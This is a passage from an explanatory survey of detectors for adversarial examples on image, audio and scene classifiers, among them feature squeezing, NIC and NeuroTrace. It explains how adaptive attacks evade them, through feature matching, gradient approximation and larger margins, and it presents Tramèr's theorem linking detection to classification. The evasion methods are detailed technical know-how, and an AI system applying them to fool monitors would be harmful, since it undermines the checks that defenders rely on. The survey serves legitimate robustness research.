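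Natural images meet both conditions at once, so the conditions are compatible, although Yu and colleagues called them "mutually exclusive". The defence needed it to be true that no misclassified image near the original can meet both. The curves show only that one search did not find such an image.

Tramèr and colleagues had reasons to doubt the search. It combined four goals but put a weight on only one, and it could only approximate the gradients of two. The code also, unusually, moved pixels in proportion to the gradient, whereas a standard L-infinity attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that helps the attack. The gradient can shrink to a hundred-thousandth or less when the classifier is confident, so the attack could stall. The detector counted its steps with the same procedure, and Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with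 the standard one.

Their own attack did not put the two tests into a formula at all. Starting from an image x, they spent 100 steps making a confidently misclassified version x′, then looked at the straight line between the two:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x.

At α = 0 the image is the original, and at α = 1 it is the confident adversarial example. The label changes from right to wrong somewhere in between. Just past that point, the image is close to the boundary but noise disturbs the model's output. At α = 1, the output withstands noise but the image is too far from the boundary. Because both tests have tolerances, images along some stretch of the line often pass both.

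They found this point by repeatedly halving the line between the original and x′. If the midpoint withstood noise but was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original. If it was close enough to the boundary but failed the noise test, they moved towards x′. If it failed both tests, they made a new x′ and started again. Testing 1,000 points along the line had also worked in many cases, but it sometimes skipped the right point, and it took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own attack on every candidate.

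The halving search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The two tests had made gradient descent fail without making adversarial examples rarer.

### Cutting a recording short

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a check for speech recognition that transcribes a recording twice, once in full and once with the end cut off, and compares the short transcript with the beginning of the full one. The system transcribed one natural recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", which is close enough to pass. It transcribed an adversarial recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone as "he goes cancer".

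The transcript comparison worked well against attackers who didn't know about it. It ranked a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random natural one about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues had also tried to disrupt attacks by rounding the audio more coarsely, lowering its sampling rate or smoothing it, but attacks they designed with knowledge of these defenses got past each one at least 90% of the time. Comparing transcripts seemed much harder to evade.

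Yang and colleagues tried three informed attacks against the check. Altering only the first part of the recording succeeded 2% of the time. Attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed, because the system transcribed the joined recording differently from its parts. The third attack altered the recording so that both the whole and its first half would produce the transcripts the attacker wanted. This nearly defeated the check when the attacker knew where the defender would cut, with detection scores between 52% and 64% depending on how the defender compared the transcripts. But when the defender cut at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, the scores rose to between 78% and 89%. Preparing for three cutting points helped the attacker somewhat, lowering the scores to between 64% and 83%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the version with a random cut was robust.

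Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of these results because the attacks sometimes failed even though they had no limit on distortion. An attacker who can change a recording by any amount should eventually succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. They could not identify the fault because the attack code was not public.

They rebuilt the third attack with almost the same formula. For a recogniser f, an altered recording x′ and a target sentence t, they minimised

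L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre).

Here L measures how far a transcript is from its target, x′_pre is the recording with its end cut off, and t_pre is the beginning of t, with as many characters as the recogniser currently produces for x′_pre. Taking t_pre from the target sentence is important because both transcripts then move towards the same fixed sentence, so progress on either brings them closer to agreement. If the attacker instead pushed the short transcript towards the current full transcript, which the detector compares it with, the two goals would conflict, because the full transcript is still wrong for most of the search.

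To deal with the random cut, Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack against cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% simultaneously, and the results also held for cuts in between. Once an example worked, they tightened the limit on distortion and continued. The attack produced the target sentence and passed the check every time. The median L-infinity distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels, compared with 41 for an undefended system, so the check increased the distortion needed by about 12%. They do not consider this a meaningful gain.

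### Checking that a scene makes sense

Some researchers have compared a model's answers about different parts of a scene. An object detector finds and labels every object in a picture, and the labels normally fit together. For example, a traffic light usually appears near cars or a road. In 2020 Shasha Li and colleagues trained a network for each class of object on the context in which that class normally appears. If an attacker changes the label of one object in a street to "refrigerator", the new label doesn't fit its surroundings.

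In 2022, Zikui Cai and colleagues designed attacks to evade this check by choosing the whole list of labels in advance. Their method uses records of which objects occur together to pick a false label that suits the scene, and also changes the labels of neighbouring objects where that makes the combination more plausible. Their attack fooled a system that checked context much more often than attacks that ignored context did, even though the attacker never queried the system.

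Having to fit the context still makes the attack harder for this attacker, in a way that distortion does not measure. An attacker who only wants the stop sign to vanish from the list of labels can probably find a substitute that belongs in a street, but one who needs a particular wrong label may find that no plausible scene contains it, or may have to alter several objects to make it fit.

In 2023 Yanmao Man and colleagues proposed a check for driverless cars that compares an object's label with its track across successive video frames. Pedestrians and cars differ in shape, size and speed, so a pedestrian mislabeled "car" will usually still move like a person. To pass, an attacker has to distort both the label and the apparent track over many frames. The team added data such as the speed of the car carrying the camera, and reported catching 99% of adaptive attacks at a false positive rate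 of 5%. The team devised these attacks itself, so the 99% figure needs the same caution as the 71.4% for the noise check. But the attacker also faced a harder task here than matching ten logits on one still image.

### Stacking several checks

If one comparison is too easy to satisfy, a defender could require several. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), simplifies an image in more than one way and compares the class probabilities before and after each simplification. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes spread over many pixels, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood removes large changes to a few pixels. For each simplified copy, the detector adds up the absolute differences in probability across the classes, giving a score between 0 and 2. It flags the image if the highest score exceeds the tolerance. A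 follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports that the method detected the strongest attacks of the time with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each simplification separately and then the joint detector. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried. The table gives the mean L2 distortion required.

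| Images | No defence | Fewer colours only | Median smoothing only | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attacker needed 23% more distortion to evade the joint detector than to evade colour reduction alone. MNIST images suit the method because they are already nearly black and white and lose little when simplified.

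On CIFAR-10, beating the two checks together took less distortion than beating colour reduction alone, probably because the search against colour reduction stopped short. An image that passes the joint detector gets nearly the same probabilities when its colours are reduced, so it should usually also fool a classifier that sees only the reduced colours. A distortion of about 0.6 should therefore have been enough in both cases, rather than the 0.945 found for colour reduction alone. Rounding colours leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues had to rely partly on luck to find images that survived it. Even so, the adversarial images that beat the joint detector on CIFAR-10 had a lower average score than the natural images, 0.168 against 0.225.

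Attackers could also evade the detector without building the simplifications into their search. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, took ordinary attacks and raised the margin by which the wrong class had to win. One untargeted attack got past the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time with the margin used in the original tests, and 96% of the time with a margin five times as large. The mean L2 distortion rose from 0.27 to 1.42, a much larger increase than He and colleagues needed, but Sharma and Chen judged that the images still looked little changed. The detector's designers had already tuned their attacks to produce confident wrong answers, but the margin they chose was too small to reveal this weakness.

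Combining three detectors from different designers, based on different ideas, did not stop an adaptive attack either. He et al. combined detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already beaten individually: a separate network applied to the image, a network applied to the classifier's inner layers, and the kernel density check. The combination flagged an image if any of the three did. To attack it, He et al. took the highest of the three scores at each step and used it in the earlier construction with an extra "detected" class. On CIFAR-10, combining the detectors raised the mean distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, still too little for a person to see.

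They also measured how often an image built to beat one detector also beat another. Images aimed at either of the two networks got past the kernel density check more than 90% of the time, so adding that check to a network helped the defender very little. Images aimed at one network fooled the other about half the time, and images aimed at the kernel density check fooled each network only about a fifth of the time. A defender can use these figures to choose which checks to combine, but they describe attacks on one detector at a time. An attacker who knows about all three can target them together, and the rise from 0.11 to 0.18 measures how much harder that is.

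Requiring agreement among many models also failed to stop attacks. Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné had proposed combining one general classifier with a set of specialists, each trained on some of the classes, and treating disagreement as a sign of attack. Ten classes require 21 models. Warren He and colleagues added up the losses of all the models that could recognise the target class and found images on which every one of them agreed on the wrong answer. The mean distortion on MNIST was 2.50, or 81% more than for a single classifier. That is a larger increase than the three stacked detectors produced, but the attack still succeeded on every image. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of networks trained to make different mistakes, for which the designers had reported 48% accuracy under attack. They reduced accuracy to 10% by running the standard attack for longer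 with larger steps, and to 0% by repeating it and adding a second kind of attack.

Every added check also raises the rate of false alarms. If ten independent checks each flag 1% of natural images, together they flag 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each check may flag only about 0.1%, which requires looser tolerances and makes every check easier to evade. The checks are seldom fully independent, so the effect is usually smaller, but it was large enough to make ten sources of noise catch fewer adversarial images than one.

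## Does it help to check a network's internal activations?

Noise checks and feature squeezing read only a network's output, which on CIFAR-10 is ten numbers that an attacker can match to those of a natural image. A monitor can also read the many thousands of activations that the network computes before the output. An attacker who knows this has to find an image that the network misclassifies but whose activations look normal at every layer. *NIC* describes a detector that checks all the layers, and reports high detection rates and a test against an attacker who knew the detector in full.

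### Value and provenance invariants

NIC adapts an approach from software security, where programmers add checks that stop a program when something happens that should be impossible. For example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers can check that its input is not negative and that it was called from one of the two lines of code that should call it. The first check catches corrupted data, and the second catches an intruder who has diverted the program onto a path it should never take.

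Each layer of a typical network sets negative activations to zero, so only some neurons stay active. An attack can therefore give active neurons unusual values or activate an unusual set of neurons in the next layer. NIC uses value invariants to check for unusual values. For each layer, it learns the region where activations fall when the network processes harmless images.

Provenance invariants cover the step from one layer to the next. Ideally NIC would learn which patterns in one layer normally go with which patterns in the next, but one network in the study had a layer with 802,816 neurons. Two such layers give about 1.6 million numbers per image, too many to learn a reliable pattern from. The designers instead cut the network off after layer l, froze it, and trained a new output layer on top to guess the class from the features available at that point. If f_l(x) is the list of activations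 at layer l for image x, and W_l holds the weights of the new output layer, the provisional answer at layer l is

D_l(x) = softmax(W_l f_l(x)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The provenance invariant is that the pair D_l(x), D_{l+1}(x) is a combination that harmless images normally produce.

The designers illustrate this with a network that tells birds, bats and dogs apart. An early layer picks out beaks, wings, teeth, feathers, fur and claws, and the next picks out more abstract features, such as four legs or two wings. For natural images, the two layers' provisional answers are often the same, such as "bat" both times or "dog" both times. They can also be "bat" and then "bird", because both animals have two wings. An image that produces "dog" and then "bird" is probably not natural, and NIC would treat it as a violation.

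They found a real case in a face recognition network that they had deliberately corrupted to identify any photograph carrying a certain patch as the actor A.J. Buckley. When they put the patch on a photograph of another actor, Mark Pellegrino, the network's provisional answer was Pellegrino at layer 17, with a probability of 0.87, and Buckley at layer 18, with a probability of 0.93. On normal photographs, a confident answer at layer 17 stays much the same at layer 18.

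NIC learns all its invariants from harmless images, so it needs no examples of attacks. For each invariant, it trains a one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around the harmless cases and scores how well a new case fits inside. A final one-class classifier combines the scores into a verdict. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that a network with R hidden layers needs 2R − 1 invariants, so one with 16 needs 31. The shape of the boundary matters a lot. In one test on MNIST, a flexible boundary caught every attack, while a straight one caught less than a quarter of those that used gradients.

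The designers also added randomness. Before training the one-class classifiers, they scaled the activations by random amounts and rounded them up or down. They trained several detectors with different random settings, so the system could pick among them on each run. An attacker therefore can't be sure which detector will check the image, and the rounding leaves no gradient to follow.

### How well does NIC catch attackers who ignore it?

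The designers tested NIC on 13 networks and 11 kinds of attack, none of which was adapted to the detector. NIC caught every attack on MNIST, and between 91% and 100% on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of about 4% or less. On ImageNet it caught at least 89% of each kind of attack, but the false positive rate ranged from 7% to nearly 16%, depending on the network.

Neither kind of invariant was enough on its own. On CIFAR-10, the value invariants caught all the images from a simple attack that shifts every pixel slightly, while the provenance invariants caught only 52%. For one attack that changes a few pixels a lot, the provenance invariants caught 98% and the value invariants 63%. A few altered pixels hardly affect the spread of values in a large layer, but they can change which neurons become active in later layers.

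In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) retested NIC alongside seven other detectors. They set its false positive rate at about 10%, which should have made detection easier. Against attacks that used the classifier's gradients but ignored the detector, NIC caught an average of 99.8% on MNIST and 78.7% on CIFAR-10. Both were the best results of the eight, but the CIFAR-10 result was well below the original figures. Against attacks that used no gradients, NIC's average detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 58.2%, compared with 88.8% and 93.0% for two other detectors.

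Part of the gap may come from the re-run itself, because Aldahdooh and colleagues used a different network and did not tune NIC's classifiers, which would have taken too long. They also recorded a detection rate of exactly 100% for every attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10. It is hard to see why a sound check would do so much worse on simpler images, so the detector may have been picking up something other than the attack.

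### The designers' own informed attack

NIC's designers also ran a white-box test, in which three detectors decided by majority vote. In outline, the attack looked for an image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖ + Σ_l ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ + Σ_l ‖D_l(x′) − D_l(x)‖ + c · ℓ(x′),

where x is the original image and ℓ falls as a wrong class pulls ahead. The two sums are there to satisfy the value and provenance invariants. The attack was untargeted.

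The attack never succeeded when the designers kept c between 0.001 and 1,000,000, but it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they removed those limits, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.98 on MNIST and 2.76 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary adversarial example took about 1 second to make on a desktop computer, while getting past one detector took about 420 seconds and getting past three took about 1,200. Many of the resulting pictures were no longer recognisable.

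Limiting c does not limit the distortion or the computing time, because c is only a setting in the attacker's formula. An attacker whose search fails at one value can try another, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence of NIC's robustness than its designers suggest. The search needed such an extreme value of c that its terms seem to have been badly out of proportion, probably because the sums over thousands of neurons far outweighed the term for changing the answer.

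The distortion figures are more impressive. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 2.76 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 13 levels out of 255, if values run from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.227 to beat a detector that checked a network's inner layers, even though their attack was targeted, which is harder. If no better attack on NIC exists, fooling it takes far more distortion than fooling the detectors of 2017, and Florian Tramèr's 2022 theorem implies that a much more robust classifier than any now known should be possible. The gap is smaller on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner had needed 3.81 to beat the kernel density check. The paper's headline figure of 1.4 times more distortion is relative to feature squeezing, which had required 2.80, not to an undefended network.

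Time is a weaker obstacle, because an attacker who needs one photograph to pass can wait twenty minutes. The time also rose roughly in proportion to the number of detectors, so training ten times as many would probably make the attacker wait only about ten times as long.

### The attack pulled in the wrong direction

All these results depend on how good the attack is, and its formula has a serious flaw. It pulls the activations of x′ towards those of the original image at every layer, including the last hidden layer. The network computes its logits from that layer, so if the activations there matched exactly, the network would give its original, correct answer. The formula therefore rewards a changed answer while penalising the changes that would produce it. This could account for both the extreme values of c and the unrecognisable pictures.

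Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function inconsistent if an attack could optimise it perfectly and still fail. They found this fault in several defenders' tests of their own defences. NIC's formula also leaves out the invariants' tolerance. The invariants accept any activations inside the boundary, but the formula keeps penalising distance from the original even after the image would pass.

NIC requires activations that look like those of some harmless image, which need not be the original. An attacker who wants a truck labelled "cat" could choose a natural picture of a cat, x_t, and match its activations in the later layers:

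minimise Σ_{l ≥ m} ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_t)‖² with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where m is the first layer to match and ε is the permitted distortion. This is feature matching, the method that defeated the noise check on logits, applied deeper in the network. Here the terms work together, because activations like the cat's satisfy the check and also produce the answer "cat".

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a version of the method that can aim for any activations the attacker specifies, not only those of a real picture. Against NIC, the attacker could aim for a point well inside the one-class classifiers' boundary, which leaves some room for an imperfect match.

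Rounding the activations would not protect NIC for long either. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way round such steps, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the real detector, including the rounding, to get its score, but calculates the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually points in a useful direction. The attacker can handle the random choice of detector by averaging over several detectors. NIC's designers mention gradient approximation in their survey of earlier work, but their own attack searched at random for an image that already passed the detector and started the optimisation from there.

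An even more jagged defence failed in the 2020 re-test. Xiao and colleagues had built networks in which each layer kept only its largest activations and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image therefore made the output jump, which was meant to leave attackers without useful gradients. Their best version, which also used adversarial training, reportedly kept 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step.

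### Why matched features pass every check computed from them

A defence in the same re-test shows how far feature matching can go. Li and colleagues had built a generative classifier, which estimates how well each possible class accounts for the image. For each class, one network turns the image into a short random code, and two others reconstruct the image and the label from that code. The classifier combines four measures of how well this works into a score, averaged over ten random codes. A detector then rejects the image if its class probabilities are unusual for the class the classifier chose.

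Standard attacks had little success against a defense with so many components. Even with a distortion limit of 25/255 on CIFAR-10, about three times the usual one, the designers' attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four measures, the one for reconstructing the label, varied much between classes. Attacking that measure alone reduced accuracy to below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

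Tramèr and colleagues then tried to minimise the detector's own score, which was slow and did not work. They succeeded when they ignored the score and used feature matching instead. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary image network first turned the pixels into a list of features, Φ(x), and everything else, including the classifier, worked from that list. The attack matched the input's features to those of a natural image x_t of another class. This fooled the classifier and the detector together every time, within an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

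If Φ(x′) equals Φ(x_t), then h(Φ(x′)) = h(Φ(x_t)) for any quantity h that a defender computes from the features. This holds whether h is a density, a distance, a second neural network or the combined vote of fifty detectors. If h involves random numbers, the two images have the same chance of raising the alarm. A monitor that works from Φ can therefore flag matched images only as often as it flags the natural images whose features they copy, and the attacker can choose to copy the ones the monitor is least likely to flag.

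In practice the match is only approximate, but the argument still holds within limits. Suppose the monitor's score s can change by at most K for each unit of change in the features. Then

|s(x′) − s(x_t)| ≤ K · ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖.

If the natural image scores 0.3, K is 5 and the features differ by 0.1, the altered image scores at most 0.8 and passes a check with a tolerance of 1. A defender could make the score more sensitive to small differences, but the monitor would then start to flag natural images, because natural images of the same class also differ from one another.

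The attacker doesn't need to know h, only the network and which layer the monitor reads. Keeping the detector secret, retraining it or choosing it at random therefore gives no protection against a close match. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that when Sabour and colleagues turned representations altered by this method back into pictures, the results resembled the images they had copied, not the ones they had started from.

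Matched images succeeded only about 90% of the time against the MNIST version of the generative classifier. But its random codes varied so much that it also misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered digits, so an attacker could have submitted the same digit repeatedly until it made a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, which did not change the accuracy. They then attacked the label measure, stopping once the image also passed the detector, and succeeded every time.

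### What would still stand in the attacker's way

The argument works only if the attacker can match the features with a small change to the image, which is much harder on an adversarially trained network. A match at one layer also carries through only to later layers, while NIC checks the earlier ones too.

The earliest layers should cause the attacker little trouble. The altered truck is almost identical to the real one in its pixels, so its first activations should look like those of a normal truck. Its last activations look like those of a normal cat. Somewhere in between, the provisional answer has to change from "truck" to "cat", and the provenance invariants are meant to detect that kind of change.

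This makes NIC a better design than a check on a single layer, but an attacker may still be able to evade it. NIC's designers found that provenance invariants from the first few layers were of poor quality, because the features there are still primitive. If provisional answers often change in those layers on natural images, an attacker could try to switch the answer there. They could also spread the change over several layers, in steps that each look ordinary, like the step from "bat" to "bird". Either approach might take considerable extra distortion.

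Nobody appears to have measured how much checking internal activations helps against attackers who know about the check. Aldahdooh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. No independent group seems to have published an attack designed for NIC, so the evidence that it resists informed attackers comes from one flawed test by its designers.

A related detector, Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), did receive an outside test. Guanhong Tao, one of NIC's designers, led the work on AmI, which checks face recognition networks. It copies the network, amplifies the neurons in the copy that matter most for recognising faces, and rejects any photograph that the copy and the original classify differently. A leading conference ranked the AmI paper in the top 3% of submissions. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*,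 showed that untargeted attacks reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, even when they took no account of the defence.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) objects that Carlini's evaluation considered only the attacks that AmI missed, and that AmI with different settings still works against the same attack. This shows that the detection rate depends heavily on the settings, but not that AmI resists an informed attacker, who would see the new settings and adjust the attack to them.

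### Mapping the whole computation

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) continues work on provenance by recording each run of a network as a graph. The nodes are neurons or groups of neurons whose activations exceed a threshold, and the links between them carry the network's weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, the graph has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 links. A second neural network, built to process graphs, then classifies the image as adversarial or not. Unlike NIC, which learns only from harmless inputs, this detector also trains on examples of attacks.

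When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, it was between 96.8% and 99% accurate on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 89% and 99% of the attacks. After training only on attacks that used the classifier's gradients, it was 98.3% accurate on attacks that did not. With the training and test attacks swapped, its accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%. These accuracy scores are consistent with a test set of only about 60 images. If so, one more mistake would lower each score by nearly two percentage points.

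The attacks were also unusually easy to see. Ben Hmida and Khan allowed an L-infinity distortion of up to 0.3, or about 77 levels out of 255, while most work on CIFAR-10 allows 8. They chose a large limit to test whether the graphs of natural and altered images would still differ under heavy manipulation, but such manipulation should disturb the activations more than a subtle attack would. Recording a graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image, so they recommend the method for audits and post-incident investigations, where a delay matters less.

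They did not test an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector together, and they call such attacks a crucial next step. The graph contains only the network's fixed weights and quantities computed from its activations, so an image whose activations match a natural image's from some layer onwards has the same graph from there on. As with NIC, the detector could catch such an image only from the earlier layers and the transition to the matching ones. The threshold for including a neuron in the graph has no useful gradient, but an attacker can approximate one, as with NIC's rounding.

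## Why is satisfying one more check usually cheap?

Many of the image detectors raised the distortion an attacker needed by less than a factor of two, and some did not raise it at all. Geometry explains much of this. An image is a list of numbers, so changing it moves a point through a space with one dimension for each number, or 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. A check rules out some of the directions in which the attacker could move but usually leaves a great many others.

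### One check on a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and labels the picture "cat" if the score reaches a threshold. A picture of a truck scores Δ below the threshold. If the attacker adds a change δ to the picture, the score rises by w·δ. The smallest change that gets the picture labeled "cat" is in the direction of w and has length Δ/‖w‖.

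Now add a monitor that computes a different weighted sum, v·x, and raises the alarm if the attacker changes it at all. The attacker has to satisfy two equations:

w·δ = Δ and v·δ = 0.

Let θ be the angle between w and v. The attacker can no longer move along v, so only the part of w perpendicular to v is of any use, and that part has length ‖w‖ sin θ. The shortest change that works now has length

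Δ / (‖w‖ sin θ),

which is 1/sin θ times what it was without the monitor.

| Angle between w and v | Distortion compared with no check |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 45° | 1.41 |
| 30° | 2.00 |
| 10° | 5.76 |
| 0° | impossible |

As the angle between the check and the classifier shrinks, the effort required of the attacker rises slowly at first. A check at 60 degrees has a good deal in common with the classifier but adds only 15% to that effort. At 0 degrees the two measure the same thing, so the attacker cannot change one without changing the other.

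A tolerance makes the attacker's task easier. For example, if w and v have length 1, the angle between them is 30 degrees and the shortfall is 3, a check that requires v·x to stay exactly the same doubles the distortion the attacker needs from 3 to 6. If the monitor lets v·x move by up to 1, the attacker can use the whole allowance and needs a distortion of only about 4.4.

A real monitor doesn't have the original image, so it can't check that v·x stayed the same, only that v·x falls within the range found in natural images. If v is close to w, the tolerance has to be wide, because natural images of cats and trucks have different scores along w. Designers can set a tight tolerance only in directions where natural images hardly vary (the blank borders of MNIST digits were an extreme case), and an attacker can often succeed without changing the image in those directions.

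### Many checks at once

With k checks, the change has to be perpendicular to k directions, which leaves n − k of the original n dimensions. The cost is easy to estimate if the directions are random. Let w have length 1. Its n squared coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/n each, and the n − k coordinates still open to the attacker contribute about (n − k)/n. The usable part of w therefore has length of about √(1 − k/n), and the distortion grows by a factor of about

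1/√(1 − k/n).

For a CIFAR-10 image, one random check adds less than 0.02% to the distortion an adversary needs, and 100 random checks add 1.7%. Doubling the distortion takes 2,304 random checks, or a single check at 30 degrees to w, so choosing a check's direction well matters far more than adding checks. Checks that measure nearly the same thing add even less than random ones, because together they rule out little more than one direction.

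*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a general version of this rule. An attacker confined to a random set of m dimensions out of d needs about √(d/m) times the usual distortion. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs only about ten times as much, which the paper notes may still be too little to see.

Neural networks are not linear, so the direction that best changes the answer differs from one image to the next, as does the direction that a check on activations measures. But a gently curving boundary is nearly flat over short distances, and ordinary adversarial examples are close to the original image. Fawzi and colleagues extended their rule to curved boundaries, with somewhat looser limits. When the attacker keeps most of the dimensions, the extended rule applies roughly when the boundary curves no more sharply than a sphere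 whose radius is five times the smallest adversarial change.

They also tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and random sets of dimensions that ranged from a quarter to a hundredth of the total. The average distortion was never more than 10% above the prediction. In a demonstration, they built the change entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, so the attacker could use only about one dimension in 228. The network classified the altered picture as a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original.

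The geometry shows that a small change satisfying the checks probably exists, but an attacker may still struggle to find it. Several of the defences described earlier worked for a while because they made gradient descent stall. Counting checks also stops being meaningful for a monitor like NIC, which reads more activations than the image has pixels. If NIC required every activation to keep its original value, the attacker could not change the image at all. It cannot require that, because natural images also differ in their activations. An ideal monitor would allow exactly the variation found in natural images.

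### A good detector would give us a good classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, with unlimited computing time, a detector that reliably catches images altered by up to a given amount can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to half that amount.

In this theorem, a detector either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε on a natural image x with correct label y if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. A classifier cannot reject, so it is robust on x only if it answers y for every such image. Robust accuracy is the share of natural images on which a system is robust. Robustness must hold for every image within ε, including any that an attacker with full knowledge would choose, so the definition describes survival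 against a white-box adversary.

From any detector that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least as many images. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier follows two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output its label. If there is none, guess.

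To see why this works, suppose that x is a picture of a truck on which the detector is robust, and that an attacker has moved it by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must answer "truck", because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different image x′ first. But going from x to x′ directly can't be further than going by way of x̂, a fact known as the triangle inequality:

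d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of the truck, where the detector must either output "truck" or reject. It did not reject x′, so it output "truck", and the classifier is right in every case.

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy lines, work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because two flipped bits cannot turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr treats natural images as the valid messages and the attacker's changes as the errors.

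The theorem also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector labels x̂ with the classifier, then rejects x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If the detector accepted an altered truck x̂ as "cat", the classifier would have to label everything within ε/2 of x̂ "cat", including the point halfway between x̂ and the original truck. But that point is also within ε/2 of the original, where a robust classifier must label everything "truck", so the detector cannot accept x̂ as "cat". The detector also rejects natural images near a decision boundary, so its guaranteed accuracy on unaltered images is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

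Tramèr's proof makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it covers probes of inner layers, noise checks, density estimates and any invariant proposed in the future. If adding a check to an image classifier made evasion very hard, it would also show how to build a highly robust classifier, which nobody knows how to do.

The recipe is slow, because searching all the images around x̂ is intractable for a deep network. If slow robust classifiers were much easier to build than fast ones, the recipe would be weaker evidence that robust detection is hard, but Tramèr doubts that they are. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on its training images, but it does far worse on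 new ones.

### Checking published claims against the theorem

The theorem provides a quick way to test whether a new detector's claimed robustness is plausible, by comparing it with the robustness of the best classifier at half the distance. For example, Miller, Wang and Kesidis published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2019 whose results amount to 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier available to Tramèr reached 30% at that distance.

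Most designers had not reported robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr calculated a minimum by subtracting every failure rate from 100%. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector flagged at most 20% of natural images and missed at most 19% of attacks within an L2 distance of 4.0. The underlying classifier misclassified 5% of images. The robust accuracy is therefore at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%, even if none of these failures overlap, while the best classifier at a distance of 2.0 reached 10%.

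Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. The table shows some of the results, mostly for detectors described earlier.

| Images | Detector | Distance ε | Implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
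| CIFAR-10 | NIC | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise check (Roth and colleagues) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative classifier (Li and colleagues) | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | NIC | L-infinity, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
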